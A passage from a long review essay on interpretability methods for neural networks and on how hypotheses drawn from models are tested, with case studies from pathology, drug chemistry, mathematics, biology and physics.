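Integrated gradients had a mixed result. Several layers into the randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. The formula explains why the outline survives. Each pixel's score is

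(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for pixel i),

where b is the baseline. Since black pixels get no credit under a black baseline, the heatmap of a white digit on a black background has the shape of the digit whatever the weights are.

A heatmap that fails these tests may still show something true about the picture, such as where its edges are, but it is not evidence of what the network learned. However, the test result depends partly on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks on which guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. For example, if a picture contains only one object, a faithful heatmap and an edge detector may both highlight it. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) therefore advises against relying on the test alone to compare methods, though it still uses the test.

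### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They used language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

- the trained model;
- the model before any training;
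- a model with random weights, matched to the trained weights in mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for words or parts of words;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a word occurred, so that it could not recognise any word.

The autoencoders were trained on 100 million words or parts of words. They had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the descriptions were then tested. In the largest Pythia model tested, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions did worse than the trained ones.

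Some features are easy to describe but come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. One feature in an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical equipment or running shoes. Another, in a model with random weights, responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". A random network still gives similar activations each time it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can pick out the word.

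Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, using the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is each word's share of the activation. A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, whereas features in the randomised models continued to respond to only one or a few words. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions well.

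Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that an average score can't show that autoencoders have found something learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The result may also be specific to language. They cite earlier work on chess models, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that rare words often correspond to rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

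### Keeping the model and randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder, leaving the language model unchanged, to test whether the autoencoder's scores depend on finding the right directions. Most of their experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and autoencoders with 73,728 features.

In their mildest version, each direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used single features to detect concepts such as sentiment, the constrained autoencoders scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

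The directions in this version are still partly learned. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training had a lot of room to adjust each direction. When the directions could not move at all, the share of variance that one design reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Learning the directions therefore matters, but it barely changes the results of the usual interpretability tests.

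Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on data whose true features were known. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the right number of features. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. Yet all four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance.

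Nobody knows the right answer for a real model, but researchers can check whether an autoencoder retrained from a different random starting point learns the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders of about 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. They concluded that a set of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

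More recently, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other features mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording, but they tend to lie in the same regions of activation space in every run. Since different runs can find different directions within the same region, the region may belong to the model even if no single direction within it does.

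Stability is also becoming easier to check and improve. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim and Dasari, 2026) shows that a single run can be used to predict which features will reappear in other runs, mainly from how many similar features surround them. *Aligned Training* (2026) changes the training so that different runs learn the same features more often. But it reports that an earlier design seemed stable only because every run started from the same point, so similarity between runs can be a product of the method.

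### What an intervention adds

A feature can be stable and easy to describe without affecting the model's output. Researchers test whether a feature affects the output by changing its activation. In one case, replacing Texas features with California ones changed a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Boge describes a 2018 study in which Bau and colleagues switched off units that were active where an image-generating network drew trees. The more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees the pictures contained.

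An effect on the output isn't enough to show that a model uses a feature, because moving the activations along almost any direction changes the output. Suppose a model has two units with activations a₁ and a₂, and its output is y = a₁. Moving the activations by 1 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes the output by 0.6, although the model doesn't use that direction as a variable. In general, a small step δ along d changes the output by about δ(∇y · d), which is zero only if d is at right angles to the gradient. Researchers therefore need to compare a feature with random directions and check that its effect is specific.

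In one test, Korznikov and colleagues replaced some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still have its people speaking French. Fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.73, and those with completely fixed random directions still scored about 0.6. Random directions can do this well because the test selects which of the thousands of features to replace, and many random directions together can produce almost any change. A successful edit therefore shows that the model represents country and language separately enough to change one without the other, but not that the autoencoder found the directions the model uses to represent them.

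Intervening on a feature also doesn't show why the feature is useful. If an X-ray network has a feature that detects which hospital an image came from, switching it off could change the network's pneumonia scores, but only the patient records would show why the hospital predicts pneumonia.

### When different models share features

If a feature belongs to the data, different models should find it. In 2024, Huh and colleagues went further and proposed that models become more alike as they become more capable, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, because they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

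One way to test this is to compare nearest neighbours. Suppose an image model receives photographs and a language model receives their captions. For any photograph, we can list the ten photographs closest to it in the image model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If four of those captions belong to photographs on the first list, the overlap is 0.4. Other measures compare how all the inputs are arranged, including how far apart they are.

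Large models can score highly on such measures by chance. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated this effect by shuffling the data to remove any real correspondence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after correcting for chance, measures of the whole arrangement largely stopped rising with model size. The overlap in neighbours still grew, though the models did not agree on the distances between neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a trend when researchers report only the best match among many layers, so the wider claim remains open.

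Similarity can also come from the design of the models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using CKA, which measures how similar the overall arrangement of their representations is. A score of 1 means the arrangements are the same up to rotation and scale. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. The trained models may still have learned similar features, since training could replace similarities due to design with others due to data. But a high score is weak evidence of shared learning unless it is compared with the score for untrained models.

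*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't assess whether two models learn the same representation until we specify what counts as the same, and on which inputs. If any linear transformation is allowed, and one model's activations on 1,000 inputs are linearly independent, some transformation will map them exactly onto any other model's activations on those inputs.

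*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models become alike as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that they may converge on a statistical model of whatever produced their data. Agreement between models cannot support a stronger conclusion than that. Two networks trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH would probably both learn to recognise the hospital, a feature that belongs to the scans and not to pneumonia. Agreement would be better evidence about the disease if the networks had learned from data collected in different ways.

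### Patterns that predict but mean nothing to people

Some patterns in the data are useful to networks but invisible to people. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these examples often exploit real patterns in the data, though many researchers had regarded them as faults in the network.

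They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

and robustly useful if this remains true after the most damaging small change δ to each input:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

This definition mentions only inputs and labels, so a feature in this sense can exist without any network.

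A useful feature can easily fail to be robust. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each of 10,000 pixels has a brightness of 0.02y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all the pixels is 0.02y plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time. If someone shifts every pixel by 0.04 against the label, the change is tiny compared with the noise in each pixel, but the average becomes −0.02y plus the same noise as before, so its sign is wrong about 98% of the time.

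To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly until a standard network put it in a different class, then labeled the picture with that class. A picture of a dog could still look like a dog to people but carry the label "cat". They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They chose each new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as relabeling every dog as a cat. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs from two collections.

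| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new classes by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned what dogs look like to people would label every ordinary dog a cat. The networks must have learned something else from the altered pictures that is also present in unaltered photographs.

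Eric Wallace objected that the first network had learned from correct labels, and that the altered pictures could have passed on what it had learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this point in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), but reply that only the invisible patterns could have carried the information.

Some adversarial examples are faults of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed alterations that did not fool other networks and could not be used to train a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. Two failures that look the same can therefore have different explanations, one in the data and one in the model.

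*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of whether the invisible patterns are as useful as ordinary visual features. If they are, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The paper concludes that the patterns fail this test. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because a pattern can predict the label and still be of little use for anything else.

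### Real patterns or artefacts?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that a predictive pattern can be an artefact, which arises systematically from the interaction between an instrument and the world and is neither a property of the object nor random noise. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. This is the Doppler effect, which can be used to work out the train's speed, but a listener who had never heard of it would draw a false conclusion about the horn.

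The invisible patterns in photographs might similarly arise from the way networks process images. But Buckner also takes seriously the possibility that the patterns are properties of the objects, even though people can't perceive them. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor and can see real differences in a bird's plumage that are invisible to most people.

To tell the two apart, Buckner recommends finding out which network designs produce which patterns, and looking for the same pattern with very different methods. Ilyas and colleagues did some of this by training five designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. The patterns are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one design. But networks trained in similar ways on the same photographs could share an artefact,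 so the result doesn't settle Buckner's question.

### Succeeding without the human concept

In Boge's account, networks have functional concept proxies instead of concepts. Boge defines a proxy relative to a set of tasks. It plays the same causal role as a concept in those tasks, but not in some others.

For example, switching off the tree units in the image-generating network removed trees from its pictures, much as someone who lost the concept of a tree might stop drawing them. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges, and Boge argues that a network that connects beds with smudges has learned which pixels tend to occur together, not what a bed is. This argument isn't conclusive, because the study looked at single units. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a unit can mix patterns that the network represents by different directions.

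The definition is useful even to someone who rejects that argument, because it ties a claim about a feature to particular tasks. The claim that a network has a feature for pneumonia becomes the narrower claim that, on scans from two particular hospitals, a certain direction does what the concept of pneumonia would do. Testing the network at a third hospital could show that the direction was only a proxy for pneumonia.

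### What each kind of evidence supports

Showing both that a model uses a feature and that the feature is a real regularity in the data takes at least two tests, such as intervening on the model and testing a prediction about new inputs.

| Evidence | What it supports about the model | What it supports about the data |
|---|---|---|
| A description predicts where the feature is active | The activations vary with the described pattern, perhaps even without training | The pattern occurs in the inputs |
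| The feature disappears when the weights are random | Training produced the feature | Little, since the network may have memorised accidental details |
| The feature reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder | The activations probably have structure there | Nothing beyond the inputs used |
| Changing the feature has a specific effect that random directions lack | The output depends on the feature | Nothing |
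| Models of different designs share the feature, and untrained ones do not | The feature is not a quirk of one model | It is probably a regularity in the data they share, which may be accidental |
| A new network trained only on the pattern succeeds on ordinary inputs | The original network was sensitive to the pattern | The pattern predicts the label, but may be an artefact |

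## What has been learned about the world by explaining models, and how was it tested?

A network can use a feature that is a real regularity in its data but reveals nothing about the phenomenon, such as the traces that hospitals left in X-rays. Boge and Mosig therefore require any explanation of the world drawn from a model to lead to predictions that new experiments could refute. Most of the best-known cases begin with an attribution or a learned feature that suggests a hypothesis, but they differ greatly in how well researchers have tested it.

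### What makes a test informative

Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to show why explanations matter. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind demonstrated that lemons cured the disease, yet for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Sailors had been boiling the juice, storing it in copper tubes or replacing the lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C in the 1930s explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic cure. Users of a network that predicts well for unknown reasons likewise can't tell in advance when it will stop working.

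An explanation is testable only if some results would lead people to reject it, and it is precise enough for them to tell which. Boge and Mosig compare untested explanations to the "just so stories" of evolutionary biology, in which someone can always think of a use for any trait.

A single result rarely settles a scientific question, so they treat testing as a matter of degree. They take a measure of explanatory power from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach:

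power = [P(H|E) − P(H|not E)] / [P(H|E) + P(H|not E)].

H is the hypothesis, E is the new evidence, and every probability takes the earlier evidence into account. The measure is 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E. Suppose H would have a probability of 0.8 if an experiment gave the result E, and 0.2 if it didn't. The explanatory power is then (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6.

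High explanatory power doesn't make H probable. If the two probabilities were 0.008 and 0.002, the explanatory power would also be 0.6, although H would almost certainly be false. Researchers therefore also need to consider H's rivals. In Boge and Mosig's account, new evidence rules out a rival if both hypotheses explain the old evidence, they compete, and H predicts the new result while the rival predicts its absence. For example, when Robert Brown saw grains from pollen jiggling in water, a vital force could have explained the motion. He then saw the same motion in grains of inanimate material, which a vital force could not explain.

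Suppose two explanations of a heatmap each have a probability of 0.5, and a laboratory result has a probability of 0.95 if the first is true and 0.05 if the second is. If the result occurs, the first explanation's probability rises to 0.95. If the result had a probability of 0.95 under both explanations, each would stay at 0.5. A good test of a claim drawn from a model is therefore one where the result the claim predicts would be unlikely if a plausible rival explanation were true.

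### Testing the tissue instead of the picture

Developers usually test a model on more data of the same kind, and people usually check a heatmap by looking again at the picture it came from. Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, propose going back to the physical sample. In their framework the model produces two outputs,

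f(x) = (y, h),

where y is the usual label and h is something people can interpret, such as a heatmap. An explanation is a hypothesis that connects h with the sample from which the data x came. Since the hypothesis is about the sample, researchers can test it by measuring the sample in another way.

The researchers tried this on 200 bowel tissue samples, 100 with tumours and 100 without. An infrared microscope recorded 427 values for every pixel, too many for anyone to judge the images by eye. The training labels recorded only whether each sample contained cancer. The network first computes a map with a value between 0 and 1 at each point, then computes the label from this map alone. Training rewarded maps that were active in cancer samples and inactive in healthy ones. The researchers hypothesised that the active regions were tumour and associated tissue.

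Because infrared imaging leaves the tissue unchanged, the researchers could stain the same slices with the dyes pathologists normally use. A pathologist marked the tumour-associated regions on three slices from the test set. The researchers compared the network's region A with the pathologist's region B using the Dice score, 2|A∩B|/(|A| + |B|), which is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. All three slices scored above 0.5.

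Schuhmacher and colleagues call this good agreement, but the network's region always lay within the pathologist's, so a score of 0.5 means that the network's region is only a third the size of the pathologist's. What the network marked was therefore tumour-associated, but it may have missed much of the tumour-associated region. The researchers attribute some of the gap to the difficulty of marking tumours on these slides. The result still counts against a rival hypothesis that Boge and Mosig consider, that the map merely shows bright pixels, because bright pixels would probably not have stayed inside the tumour. A stricter test would use more slices and fix in advance the score at which the hypothesis fails.

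The second measurement also has to differ from the first. The researchers trained another network on images of stained tissue, and point out that they could not use staining as the second experiment because it had already supplied the input.

Boge and Mosig conclude that this case explains the model, not the disease. The test supports the claim that the network responds to tumours, but reveals nothing new about tumours.

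### A mechanism that doctors already knew

Some tumours have defects in the genes that repair copying errors in DNA, so errors build up in short repeated sequences called microsatellites. Doctors want to identify these tumours because the defect helps predict whether immune therapy will work. Boge and Mosig discuss a 2023 study by Wagner and colleagues, whose network recognises such tumours from tissue images accurately enough for clinical use. One of the network's eight heatmaps highlighted regions rich in mucus, as a pathologist would expect from the known mechanism.

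This explanation is about the body, but almost all of it came from existing knowledge. The researchers used the mechanism to interpret the heatmaps, so the heatmaps can't count as a new test of the mechanism. A discovery would have required a heatmap that highlighted something outside the known mechanism, followed by an experiment to test that finding.

Researchers also need to check whether an explanation is right about the model. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* describes tests in which researchers changed patches of tissue images and observed the effect on the output of networks that detect the spread of breast cancer. Attention maps, a common kind of heatmap in this field, often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the predictions. So a heatmap can match a pathologist's expectations without showing what the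 network relied on.

### Caffeine and molecules with two targets

Boge and Mosig's strongest case comes from drug research. Some drugs work by acting on more than one protein, and chemists want to know what gives a molecule this ability. In *Machine learning reveals that structural features distinguishing promiscuous and non-promiscuous compounds depend…*, Feldmann and Bajorath (2021) made more than 860,000 predictions with machine learning models and found that molecules that act on two proteins have distinguishing features, but these features depend on which proteins are involved.

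In *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features*, Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021) then tried to identify the features for particular pairs of proteins. One pair was the adenosine A2A receptor and monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine and similar substances. Their database listed 52 molecules that act on both proteins and 5,498 that act on only one. The models were random forests, not deep networks, and their inputs recorded which small groups of neighbouring atoms each molecule contains.

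The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies for the two kinds of molecule, was 0.95. When the researchers applied the same models to a pair with a different second protein, balanced accuracy fell to 0.48, about the same as guessing. They then used Shapley values to find the atom groups that contributed most to correct predictions of dual action. They took the top five groups from each molecule and kept the ten that occurred most often overall. In several molecules, these groups fitted together to outline caffeine.

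The caffeine structure was present in 27 of the 52 dual-target molecules and 135 of the 5,498 others. So according to the database, 17% of the molecules with the structure acted on both proteins, compared with 0.5% of those without it. The model picked out the structure, but anyone who knows to look for it can do this count without a model.

This suggests the hypothesis that a molecule's caffeine structure helps cause its dual action. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found an earlier study that reported caffeine derivatives acting on both proteins. Boge and Mosig accept this as independent confirmation because the study covered a different class of molecules from those in the database sample.

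This test is weaker than a new experiment. The study shows that some caffeine derivatives act on both proteins, but not that adding the caffeine structure to other molecules would make them do so. The pattern in the database could also have another explanation. Many of the 135 molecules may never have been tested on both proteins, and the researchers found records of weak activity on the second protein for 17 of them. If chemists were more likely to test caffeine derivatives than other molecules on both proteins, the caffeine structure would be common among the known dual-target molecules even if it had no special effect. Boge and Mosig suggest experiments that could settle the matter, such as altering the caffeine structure or comparing large and varied groups of molecules with and without it.

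Later work has mostly examined the models. *Explaining Multiclass Compound Activity Predictions Using Counterfactuals and Shapley Values* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2023) found small changes to molecules that reverse a model's prediction. These changes could help chemists choose which molecules to make, but until someone makes them, they show only how the model behaves. *Explaining Accurate Predictions of Multitarget Compounds with Machine Learning Models* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2023) found that, surprisingly, models built for individual proteins could also predict multi-target molecules accurately. A dual-target molecule may often just combine what each protein requires, in which case a special dual-target structure would explain less.

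### Is the explanation of the model sound?

Before running an experiment, researchers need some reason to think that the attribution method has described the model correctly. The true explanation of a deep network is usually unknown, so they can't compare the method's output with it. Schuster and Boge (2025) propose checking for consistency instead, in two stages, in *How can we trust opaque systems?*

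Each method must first pass a test on its own, which they call explanation method robustness. It should give similar explanations for similar cases or models, and different explanations for different ones. Only then does it matter whether several methods agree, which they call explanatory robustness. For one case z, two methods agree if

d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε,

where X(z) and X̂(z) are the two explanations, φ converts the second into the form of the first (for instance, Shapley values into a heatmap), d is a measure of distance, and ε is a tolerance that depends on the context. The methods must have the same goal, and they should not go on agreeing when the cases are very different.

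The order matters because methods can share a fault. Two methods that always outline the edges in a picture would agree perfectly, whatever the network had learned. Several popular methods fail one of the checks. Many heatmaps barely change when researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers. Some change when every input shifts by a constant amount, even though the predictions stay the same. In some studies, LIME and SHAP rarely agreed.

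Schuster and Boge say that an explanation must meet these criteria to be trusted, but that meeting them doesn't prove it correct. They leave it to future studies to determine how closely robustness and correctness are related. LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values all assign importance to suppressor variables, but that agreement doesn't make these variables good clues to the phenomenon, so an explanation can be robust without being correct. Conversely, a hypothesis that survives a good experiment is well supported even if it came from an unreliable heatmap. Robust explanations mainly help researchers avoid testing bad ideas.

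### Findings that people checked without the model

The clearest success comes from mathematics, where a proof can replace the experiment. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies et al., 2021) studied knots, which are closed loops in space. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however the loop is bent, as long as it is not cut. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot, and another, the signature, comes from algebra. Nobody knew of a close connection between the two kinds.

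The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. It did much better than chance, which suggested that there was a connection to find. Gradient attributions singled out three of the inputs, and a network that received only those three did about as well. The mathematicians combined the three into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that twice the signature differs from the slope by an amount limited by the knot's volume. The conjecture held in several large collections of knots, but they then constructed knots that broke it. They added another geometric quantity, the injectivity radius, and proved that

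|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

for every hyperbolic knot K, where σ is the signature and c is a constant. The proof doesn't depend on the network, or on whether the attributions described it correctly. The failed conjecture is just as instructive, since a pattern that held throughout the available data was not true in general.

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Felix Wong and colleagues measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether the compounds harmed human cells. They trained deep networks on the results, applied the networks to about 12 million other compounds, and searched for the parts of molecules that accounted for high predicted scores. They then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory to confirm their results. Compounds that shared such parts were more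 likely to work, and one new structural class was effective against drug-resistant *S. aureus*, including in infected mice.

This test meets Boge and Mosig's requirement well, because the compounds could have failed it. It confirms that molecules of this class kill the bacteria, but it doesn't show how. Further laboratory experiments suggested that they disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane. A drug for patients would also need clinical trials.

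Studies of the eye show how to keep a hypothesis separate from its test. In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors knew of no visible difference. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained their own network, studied its heatmaps and listed 14 possible differences between male and female retinas. Nine appeared in a separate set of images, and five of those appeared again in a third set. For example, the blood vessels in male retinas were longer and had more branches.

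At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce on average about 0.7 false findings among 14 hypotheses, so the third set was a useful safeguard. The researchers also taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who at first judged sex from the images no better than chance and became much better after the training. The five differences are therefore well supported as facts about retinas in such images. Their biological cause is still unknown, and the measurements don't prove that the network relied on these differences.

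Chess experts have also learned from a network, AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts, represented as directions in AlphaZero's activations, that corresponded to its choice of moves. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four grandmasters attempted puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new puzzles.

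This shows that strong players can learn something from the concepts. But an answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would choose, so the result doesn't show whether the concepts help people win games. There were also only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

### Biological hypotheses that still need a test

Researchers have recently looked for new biological facts in the features that large models learn. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou used sparse autoencoders to extract features from a model trained on protein sequences. One feature responded to a known protein motif, and was also active on a protein whose entry in a major database didn't mention the motif. A second database confirmed that the motif was there, so the finding was an omission in the first database rather than a new fact about proteins.

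The most ambitious claim concerns Alzheimer's disease. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes how Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters developed by the company Prima Mente, can help detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's from fragments of DNA in the blood. Scientists had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA. In early 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* that the model relied mainly on the lengths of the fragments instead.

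In an analysis using a sparse autoencoder and gradient attribution, nine learned features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Goodfire then turned this into a hypothesis that could be tested without Pleiades. The researchers computed seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 chosen most consistently when they resampled the data. They fitted a simple logistic regression to data from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from another study.

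| What the simple classifier used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The second group differed from the first in age, how doctors had made the diagnosis, and possibly how staff had processed the blood. A pattern that arose by accident in the first study would probably not have reappeared there, so the hypothesis could have failed this test. But 25 people is a very small sample. The interval for fragment length begins just above 0.5, the value expected from guessing, and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation.

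Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's. The AUC was only 0.51, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's. Another explanation is that the classifier doesn't transfer to data collected in a different way, whatever the disease. Testing Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients from the same clinic, with the same blood processing, would distinguish between these explanations.

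Fragment length is a promising candidate for a blood test, but its connection with the biology of Alzheimer's is still a hypothesis. Goodfire's research report describes the finding as an early proof of concept, with validation in larger groups under way, and says that fragment length might reflect the disease or merely something correlated with it. This more careful description is better than the one in the company's *Life Sciences*, which calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

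The same caution applies to other announcements. MIT's Picower Institute reports that a model called FINGERS-7B has identified biomarkers for a stage of Alzheimer's that can precede memory symptoms by a decade or more. The most convincing test would be to measure these biomarkers in healthy people and see who becomes ill. Goodfire also reports leading results in predicting which of 839,000 genetic variants in the public database ClinVar cause disease. That is evidence that the model predicts accurately, but a proposed reason why a particular variant is harmful would need its own experiment.

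### Accurate predictions without the law

All these projects assume that a model which predicts well has found something worth extracting. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on planetary orbits, where the underlying laws are already known. They trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

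They then asked whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which a planet's future depends on its state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). Using a method called the inductive bias probe, they trained the model further on 100 small artificial tasks, in which the right answer was a simple function of the state, and examined how it filled in missing answers. A model that relied on the state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. This model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

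In a more direct test, they trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers searched for a formula that matched the model's predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true state.

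They found something similar in the board game Othello, where their models nearly always chose legal moves. When they trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. The model had learned enough about the board for its original task, but not necessarily more.

A faithful explanation of the orbit model would therefore have revealed a collection of rules of thumb and no law of gravity. But the experiment shows only how the model adapts to new tasks, and a model could contain useful information that it fails to use when trained further. The experiment also covers only one way of building such a model.

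*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began training with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and when Liu and colleagues used the trained vectors to reconstruct a circular orbit, they got four fuzzy clouds of points.

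Researchers used a simpler set of simulated orbits and made three changes. They gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to its inputs during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions it received. With a long history of positions, the model fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton, but it represented forces when it received only the most recent positions.

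Newton's laws explain why a short view is enough. If Δt is a short time step, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two recent positions and the acceleration are sufficient, whereas someone fitting an ellipse benefits from seeing more of the orbit.

This counters the claim that such networks can't learn Newtonian mechanics, but it also makes explanation harder, because two models trained on the same orbits can embody different theories depending on a choice their developers made. Liu and colleagues limited the model's context because they knew that Newton's laws are local in time. That assumption is much more general than the law of gravity, but scientists studying an unknown process might not know to make it.

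They would then need a prediction on which the theories differ. The simulations by Vafa and colleagues couldn't be used to get one, because they left out the planets' pull on each other, and without it every orbit is an ellipse, as Kepler described. In the real solar system, the planets disturb each other's orbits. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by using Newton's theory to work out where an unseen planet must be to cause the irregularities in Uranus's orbit.

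## Which target should be explained, and for whom?

An astronomer looking for a law of gravity has little use for an accurate description of a network that predicts orbits by rules of thumb, but an engineer who has to decide when to rely on that network needs one. Writers on explainable AI (XAI) disagree about whether either aim, explaining the phenomenon or explaining the model, should come first.

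### The model, the world or whatever the user needs

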